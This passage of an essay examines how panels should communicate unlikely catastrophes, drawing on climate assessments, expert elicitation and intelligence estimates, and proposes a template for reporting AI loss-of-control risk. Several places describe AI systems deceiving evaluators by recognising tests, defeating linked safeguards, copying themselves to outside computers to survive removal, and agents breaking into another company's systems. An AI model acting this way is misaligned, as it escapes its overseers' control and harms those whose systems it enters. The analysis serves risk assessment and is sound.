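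These are the participants' views and not IPCC policy. The panel's seventh assessment will be the first to have a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points. An early IPCC draft of the outline called them "high impact events", but the title agreed by the IPCC (2025) added "low-likelihood", which still appears in the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026). The chapter's writers may therefore have to explain that its title doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

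Storylines are useful when nobody can defend a probability estimate, but a finance minister can't calculate an expected cost without one. A vivid storyline may also frighten people more than the evidence warrants. The workshop's organisers blamed "emotive communication narratives" for confusing the public and causing some people to lose interest.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Structured expert judgement quantifies events that models can't yet handle. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 ice-sheet specialists at two workshops in 2018. For each quantity, the specialists gave a middle value, a low value they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

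They also answered 16 test questions from their field whose true answers the researchers could find. For a well-calibrated expert, about 14 of the 16 true answers should lie between the low and high values, with roughly half of them above the middle values and half below. If six lie outside, the expert is overconfident. The researchers gave more weight to well-calibrated experts and to those who gave narrower ranges, so that nobody could score well just by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration fell below a cutoff got no weight, and only eight of the 22 influenced the result.

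The team combined these judgements about the ice with existing projections for warming sea water, mountain glaciers and water stored on land.

| Warming by 2100 | Median sea-level rise, 2000–2100 | 5% chance of exceeding | 1% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.69 m | 1.26 m | 1.63 m |
| 5 °C | 1.11 m | 2.38 m | 3.29 m |

Engineers can use these figures to design a sea wall, which is hard to do with a curve that "cannot be ruled out". The figures also show how much a likely range can leave out. For 2200, with 5 °C of warming, the top of the likely range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise is 2.5 metres, but there is a 5% chance of more than 7.5 metres.

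Bamber's team also asked whether extreme outcomes tend to occur together. If Greenland and the two Antarctic ice sheets behaved independently, there would be a 5% chance that their total contribution to sea level in 2300 would exceed 8.2 metres. With the links that the experts expected, that figure rose to 9.7 metres. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which uses the same elicitation, warns that overlooking such links can lead researchers to underestimate extreme outcomes. An AI company could make the same mistake if it assumed that its safeguards would fail independently, when one deceptive model might defeat them all.

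The method's main weakness is that the tail depends on the analysts' choices. The cutoff with the best score would have given weight to only two experts. Weighting all the experts equally would have made the 90% ranges very roughly twice as wide as with those two. The team settled on eight experts so that both workshops would be represented. An earlier elicitation had led to a similar argument. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) answered two critics who wanted to combine the experts' judgements differently.

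Analysts also have to assign probabilities to outcomes above the experts' high values. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* tried several interpretations of a set of expert assessments and found that the projections differed considerably, especially in the tails. The experts in the 2018 workshops never gave a value with a 1% chance of being exceeded, so the 3.29 metres in the table comes partly from their judgments and partly from the mathematics.

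### Printing every expert's answer

A report can show every expert's answer, so that readers don't have to trust anyone's weighting of them. In 2011 the Princeton physicist Robert Socolow urged the IPCC to write more about high-consequence outcomes and to reveal disagreements among its experts. One way to show such disagreements is to draw a separate bar for each expert, with a mark for the middle value and lines for the extremes.

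In 2007, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 climate scientists about the Atlantic circulation and reported their answers individually. Assuming 4 °C of warming by 2100, eight of the 12 thought there was a real chance of triggering a collapse, and three put that chance above 40%. The IPCC's report that year called a large abrupt change in the circulation during the century "very unlikely", meaning a chance of at most 10%. The two statements are compatible, because the IPCC was not assuming 4 °C and a collapse can begin long before it is complete. But someone who read only the IPCC's sentence would not have guessed that a quarter of the specialists interviewed were so worried.

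This format preserves outliers better than any other, and it shows whether a 5% average comes from general agreement or from a few very worried people. It is also harder to interpret, and an official who has ten minutes may look for the bar that suits the policy they already favour. Publishing names could discourage honest answers, but if the answers are anonymous, readers can't check whether an outlier is the leading specialist or someone who misread the question. Bamber's team had to discard two experts' answers because they had misread the question.

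### Named dissents and standard words

Like scientific panels, American intelligence agencies have to produce joint estimates on matters where the evidence is poor. In 1951 they wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that produced the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

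The agencies now use a standard scale, in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45% and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. They also tell analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. That rule would have improved the IPCC's statement of "medium confidence" that the Atlantic circulation won't collapse. But the scale describes tail risks poorly, because its lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5%, and there is no term for a probability as low as one in a thousand.

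An agency that disagrees with a joint estimate can record its dissent in the text under its own name. In October 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence was inadequate, and the classified estimate included its reasons. After the invasion, inspectors found no active programme. The dissenters had been less alarmed than the majority, so a right to dissent doesn't necessarily make reports more frightening.

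The case also shows that the format fails when people see only a summary that leaves out the dissent. The government released a public version that month without the bureau's dissent.

### Fan charts and death curves

A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen further into the future. The Bank of England began publishing fan charts for inflation in 1996. The darkest band covers the most probable outcomes, and the bands together usually cover 90% of the probability. Readers can see at a glance how uncertain the forecast is and whether the risks are mostly on one side.

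The fan leaves out the other 10% of outcomes, which is where any catastrophe would fall. The 2009 recession was far deeper than anything inside the Bank's 2007 fans for economic growth. A fan for sea-level rise with 5 °C of warming, based on the Bamber figures, would stop at 2.38 metres and leave out the figure of 3.29. Growth-at-risk has a similar limitation. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop fan charts and publish alternative scenarios. Fan charts are also poorly suited to loss of control, which either happens or doesn't.

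Nuclear engineers use a chart that gives much more space to disasters. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least that many people. Both scales go up by factors of ten, so a frequent accident that kills ten people and a very rare one that kills 100,000 fit on the same page. Regulators can draw a line on the chart to mark the highest risk they will tolerate. The Dutch line for industrial sites requires a hundredfold reduction in frequency for a tenfold increase in deaths, so it allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in ten million years.

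A curve of frequency against severity would help with laws such as California's, which set a single threshold for catastrophe. A company would have to give one frequency for an accident that killed dozens of people and another for one that ended humanity.

The best-known example of plotting the chance of accidents against their death tolls is a 1975 American government study of reactor safety, led by Norman Rasmussen. Its summary put the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year for 100 nuclear power plants, about the same as for a meteorite strike. The comparison counted only early deaths, not deaths from cancer years later. In 1978 a review group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted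 down. The accident caused no early deaths, so it didn't refute the curve, but it made the comparison with meteorites look careless.

The reviewers still thought the study's method was valuable. Their objection to the narrow error bands would apply even more strongly to AI. Engineers there have no equivalent of decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and readers can easily mistake a smooth line on a chart for a measurement.

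### Starting with what people want to avoid

Most climate reports choose a date and estimate the most likely conditions. In *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment*, which the British Foreign Office commissioned in 2015, King, Schrag and colleagues instead asked what people most want to avoid and then how likely it is. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership adds in its summary of the report that the next step is to ask how that likelihood will change over time.

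King and colleagues assessed the risk of heat that could kill a person resting in the shade. In hot areas such as northern India, the chance of exposed people facing such heat in a given year becomes significant at about 5 °C of global warming and could exceed 50% at about 7 °C. On the highest emissions path they considered, warming of 7 °C has a very low probability by 2100 but becomes more likely than not during the following century. A report that stopped at 2100 would therefore class 7 °C of warming as a tail risk, although over a longer period it looks more like the expected result of very high emissions.

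They treated crops similarly. In their worst cases, the chance that rice in southern China would get too hot in a given year rose from near zero today to about 75% with 4 to 5 °C of warming.

This format draws attention to the worst outcomes without exaggerating how likely they are, if the probabilities are sound. Curry (2015), in *Risk assessment*, called it "far and away the best risk assessment" of global warming she had seen, although she disagreed about how much warming to expect, which suggests that people can accept the format while disputing the numbers.

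The method needs a clear threshold, and some disasters don't have one. King and colleagues admit that the thresholds for water shortage are largely arbitrary. Loss of control over an AI system would also be difficult to define, since the system might escape for an hour or permanently. King and colleagues also give no numbers for the gravest consequences. They write that severe warming could cause mass migration and the failure of many states at once, but describe the chances only in words such as "seems likely".

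### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

In May 2026, AI researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It states that the main purpose of risk assessment is to understand how severe and how likely a harm is.

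For loss of control, they ask researchers to study whether AI systems have the abilities needed for it, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, or carrying out cyberattacks, and how often and why systems use those abilities against people's wishes. They also ask how both are changing over time. They think current abilities are not yet sufficient for a loss of control, and describe assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

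They don't ask anyone to estimate the probability. This is less of a failing in a research agenda than in a report to ministers, but somebody eventually has to turn the measurements into a judgement. Casper and Mindermann also point out that tests tend to underestimate the worst case. Finding dangerous behaviour in a test proves that a model is capable of it, but a model may also be capable of dangerous behaviour that the test missed. They recommend structured methods from fields such as nuclear safety, which few AI assessors use yet.

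### A worked template for loss of control

The template below combines parts of several formats. Suppose a panel of 20 experts has to report on loss of control. Each member writes down an estimate in private, discusses it with the others and then revises it. Every finding in the table is invented.

| Part of the finding | What the panel prints |
|---|---|
| Outcome | By the end of 2035, AI systems act against their operators' instructions, nobody can stop them for at least 30 days, and more than a million people die as a result |
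| Assumption | Companies and governments keep their present safety measures but add no major new ones |
| Individual estimates | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% |
| Median and mean | 1.5% and 5% |
| Same outcome, but with the death of over a tenth of humanity | median 0.1%, mean 1% |
| Main reasons for higher estimates | Models often recognise tests, so dangerous behaviour may go unnoticed; companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI |
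| Main reasons for lower estimates | People have stopped every known escape; a system would need some way to kill on this scale while others tried to shut it down |
| Not ruled out | Human extinction; no member put the chance at zero |
| Evidence that would raise the estimates | An AI agent copies itself to outside computers and survives a month of attempts to remove it |
| Evidence that would lower them | Independent testers reliably find hidden goals that other researchers have planted in new models |

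The executive summary could give the essentials in two sentences: "Half of the panel's members put the chance of this disaster at 1.5% or less, but four put it at 10% or more, which raises the average to 5%. No member ruled out human extinction." A minister who read only the summary would learn how bad the outcome could be, roughly how likely the panel thinks it is and how much its members disagree.

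All 20 members could sign this even under a consensus rule, because they would only be agreeing on what each of them had estimated. Readers could also recalculate the mean without any estimates they distrusted. The four highest estimates account for about three-quarters of the mean, and leaving them out lowers it to 1.7%.

A precise definition of the catastrophe matters as much as the numbers, since the expert surveys of AI risk were hard to compare without a common one. The assumption behind an estimate matters too. Someone might give a low estimate because they expect governments to act in time, and a minister could misread it as a reason not to act.

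### Objections to printing the numbers

Critics could accuse the panel of false precision, since nobody can tell a 1.5% chance from a 2% chance. This would be a serious problem if the panel printed only the mean, but the template includes individual estimates. These run from 0.01% to 30%, a factor of 3,000, and few readers would conclude from them that the panel knows the answer. Replacing the numbers with "may" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers respond sensibly to such a wide range.

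Members might also exaggerate to get attention. If the most worried member wrote 90% instead of 30%, the mean would rise from 5% to 8%. The median would stay the same, and everyone could see the 90% in the list and ask for the reasons. The scoring system that Bamber and colleagues used also offers some protection, because experts get the most weight in the long run by giving their true beliefs. But it can only score the test questions, so an expert could answer those honestly and still exaggerate about the catastrophe.

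Another check is to ask members what evidence would change their minds. Suppose a member puts the chance of disaster at 2% and would raise it to 6% if an AI agent copied itself and survived for a month. The member thinks there is a 20% chance of this happening within two years. To be consistent, the member must lower the estimate to 1% if it doesn't happen in that time, because 20% of 6% plus 80% of 1% is 2%. A member who would raise the estimate after bad news but never lower it after good news is either confused or trying to promote a cause.

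Political misuse is harder to prevent. Campaigners would quote the 30% and industry lobbyists the 0.01%. As the meteorite comparison shows, people have misused reassuring figures as well as alarming ones. The panel can at least write the summary itself and print the median beside any extreme estimate in it. It would then be easy to correct a journalist who quoted only the 30%, which isn't possible with a vague phrase such as "catastrophic outcomes".

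The most serious objection is that nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the same point about ice sheets, that experts are difficult to calibrate on events nobody has observed. Overconfidence is common even in well-understood subjects, as in physicists' past estimates of the speed of light. Test questions help only partly, because someone good at predicting next year's AI benchmarks may be bad at predicting a disaster in 2035.

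The template doesn't fully resolve this objection, which is essentially Narayanan and Kapoor's. But the panel could start to build a record by asking every member how likely each warning sign, such as an agent copying itself and surviving, is to appear within two years. After several editions, it would know whose forecasts of the warning signs had been well calibrated.

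## Experiments on how readers take reports of unlikely catastrophes

Panels that play down a tail risk often fear that stating it plainly would cause panic or damage their credibility. Psychologists have tested the effect on credibility fairly well but have hardly tested whether people panic. In their experiments, giving a numerical range reduces trust in experts little or not at all, while a vague verbal caveat reduces it more. Some people do become more worried after reading about a catastrophe, but that isn't necessarily a mistake if the danger is real.

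### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probability each of eight sentences from IPCC reports was meant to convey. They collected almost 11,000 usable responses in 17 languages. One group, chosen at random, saw the IPCC's words and its table of definitions. The other also saw a numerical range inside each sentence, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

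In every country, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that matched the official definitions.

| Term | IPCC definition | Matching estimates, words only | Matching estimates, words and numbers |
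|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |

Adding numbers roughly doubled the share of correct readings, but about two-thirds of estimates for "very unlikely" were still wrong, even though the sentence gave the correct range.

Budescu told SciDev.Net journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that these readings could dilute the IPCC's message, because people would underestimate how likely some events are. That applies to dangers the IPCC calls likely, but people would overestimate tail risks. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% when the authors meant 1% thinks the catastrophe is 25 times as probable as they do. A panel that avoids numbers for fear of alarming people may therefore cause more alarm than the numbers would.

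Some of the shift towards 50% could come from careless answers. An estimate for a 5% event can be up to 95 points too high but only five points too low, so random mistakes raise the average. Even then, readers would have misunderstood the panel.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. When his team derived new definitions from American answers, about 40% of British and Australian estimates matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. The new definitions would help with everyday probabilities but not with tails, because they would widen "very unlikely", which already covers everything from one in a billion to one in ten. His suggestion to let authors print a narrower range when they have the evidence is more useful for tails, because an engineer would learn much more from "very unlikely (0.5 to 2%)" than from "very unlikely (below 10%)".

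The severity of an event can also change how people interpret a probability word. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag, reports an experiment with undergraduate science students. The students used stronger probability words for a severe event than for an equally likely mild one, and expected others to do the same. A reader who is told that a hurricane is "unlikely" may therefore think the writer has exaggerated, and assume a lower probability. The IPCC's definitions of probability words don't change with severity, so Patt and Schrag concluded that its readers could underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes.

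In *Communicating environmental risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner found the opposite: people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was severe. Their three experiments varied the severity of the outcome while trying to keep other clues to its probability the same. Because the direction of the effect is disputed, a panel can't correct for it by choosing a stronger or milder word, which is another reason to give the probability as a number.

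### Worst cases, ranges and caveats

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reporting a worst case makes scientists less credible. Robert Socolow, a co-author, had already urged the IPCC to write more about extreme outcomes. The researchers showed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction that sea level would rise about four feet in a century. Some people read only this figure, some also read that the rise could reach seven feet, and others read that it could be as little as one foot or as much as seven.

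Adding only the worst case didn't increase trust. Adding both extremes raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). These readers also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem than those who saw the single figure, as Howe explains in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

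The benefit disappeared when people also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". High trust was 4.9 points less common among them than among people who saw only the single figure. Wording like the IPCC's in 2007, which gave a range and then said that it couldn't give an upper bound, may also lower trust. But the sentence about storm surges combined an admission of ignorance with an extra danger, and readers may have disliked either. Howe's team could have separated the two by testing an unpredictable factor that might reduce the damage. A panel can't honestly drop a true caveat because it is unpopular, but it can avoid giving the caveat instead of a range.

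van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared ranges with verbal caveats directly. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, they used short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some texts gave only a figure, some added a range, and others added a sentence such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the combined change in trust, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

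| What the text added | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Caveat in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the official rate of 3.9% thought the figure was less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians did not measurably change.

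In one of the online experiments, giving a range without its central figure did reduce trust in the number. That favours giving a median alongside the spread of estimates, as the template for loss of control does. But the experiments used facts about the present, and few official statistics are as uncertain as a probability somewhere between 0.01% and 30%. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of similar research, suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

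Readers may also focus on the top of a range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* describes studies by Johnson and Slovic in which people saw more risk in a range than in a single estimate, and treated the upper limit as the most reliable figure. A minister who read the template this way would believe that the chance of disaster was 30%, although half the panel had put it at 1.5% or less. The summary should therefore start with the median.

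Printing every expert's answer can also reduce trust. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people tend to trust a source less when half the experts assert something and half deny it than when all the experts agree that the matter is uncertain. This is a reason against publishing named dissents and individual estimates. A panel could present the spread of estimates as a joint finding that all its members accept, but researchers would need to test whether readers see that as agreement or disagreement.

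*Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* reports that most respondents in a survey of German residents during the COVID-19 pandemic preferred officials to state scientific uncertainty openly. Messages that did so also seemed more likely to persuade people who doubted the government's restrictions to comply. However, what people say they would do in a survey is a poor guide to what they do in an emergency.

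### What failed predictions cost

The best argument for moderation is that false alarms reduce trust. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, of Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse made since 1970. According to the university's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and none of those 48 had come true. The disaster was an average of 22 years away in predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away in later ones.

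Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures like these make people distrust the underlying science. This is plausible, but they counted predictions and did not measure trust. The forecasts they collected are also bound to look bad because, as Rode points out, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails.

The failures are damning mainly because of how the predictions were worded. About 43% mentioned no uncertainty about the date, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich described some of his as near certain. If each of the 48 had instead given a 2% chance of disaster by its date, and they were independent, the chance that none would come true would have been 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%. It would then not have been surprising if no disaster had occurred. The study is therefore a good reason to avoid announcing a date for the end of the world, but it does little to justify leaving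 out a 2% risk.

Readers may not distinguish a warning that something could happen from a prediction that it will. NASA had said only that an Arctic ozone hole could form in 1992, and critics still accused it of crying wolf. Other people's mistakes may also lead readers to distrust a careful panel. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions and other forecasters in fewer than half, but the predictions that didn't mention it were easier to find online. Someone who has come across several of those may dismiss a moderate report before reading it.

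### Messages about AI catastrophe

A panel might leave out the risk of extinction from AI for fear of distracting people from harms they already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

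The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about extinction, so a paragraph on extinction is unlikely to distract readers from the rest of a report.

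Longer and more frightening texts can have clearer effects. As part of a study of how people describe AI, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong, but the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The researchers compared the readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones, and they asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which may explain part of that change.

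At a Harvard talk on extinction in March 2026, the audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. About 61% of the 89 people surveyed chose the same band of probabilities before and after, although the bands were up to 20 points wide and could have hidden smaller changes. These results do not suggest that the audience panicked, though the study had no control group and the speaker co-wrote it.

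The results of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggest that a sentence about extinction is more likely to leave the public indifferent than to alarm it. In the study, 1,063 Americans chose repeatedly between 18 messages about AI. They found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about existential risk the least. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they tested what might get people to sign a petition. A panel shouldn't leave out a risk because it wouldn't attract signatures.

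A real incident seems to persuade people more than an expert's authority does. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with American liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies did little to convince conservatives that a catastrophe was plausible. The firm then replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Participants now found a catastrophe plausible, and many were horrified. This evidence is only suggestive, because the firm also changed other parts of the script and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. It supports printing the reasons behind an estimate, but people may also read too much into one vivid incident, particularly if poor security explains most of it.

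*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one on science funding and the other on satellite security, in which an AI program helped participants write a personal story about a distant policy risk. Each group had about 300 people. The stories made the risks feel closer. Making a risk feel closer doesn't make it more probable, so a panel that uses a vivid storyline should print whatever it knows about the likelihood beside it.

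Fear alone may not lead people to support action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans. Fear raised the perceived risk from AI, but conveying that regulation would work seemed to matter even more in winning support for it. Scientific panels that avoid policy can say little about whether regulation would work.

### Officials are a different audience

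Nearly all these participants were members of the public who answered questions once, within minutes of reading a short text. Officials read assessments over many years, have advisers to explain them and remember which warnings came to nothing. They may understand a range better than the public does, but four of the five regional planning reports that Kopp and colleagues examined misread the IPCC's likely range.

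Panic is also possible when the average effect is small. If 98% of a bank's customers ignored a warning and 2% emptied their accounts the same day, a survey would find almost no change, but the bank might still fail. Central bankers therefore have more reason than climate scientists to worry about how readers will react, and the experiments on sea level and unemployment figures don't show that this worry is unfounded.

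An experiment with officials could test the problem more directly. Researchers could give several hundred civil servants the same evidence about AI, but vary the summary. Some would read that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", while others would read a median, a mean and a range. Each official would then divide a fixed budget between this risk and several others. If no catastrophe had occurred a year later, the researchers could issue a new warning and see which group still took it seriously.
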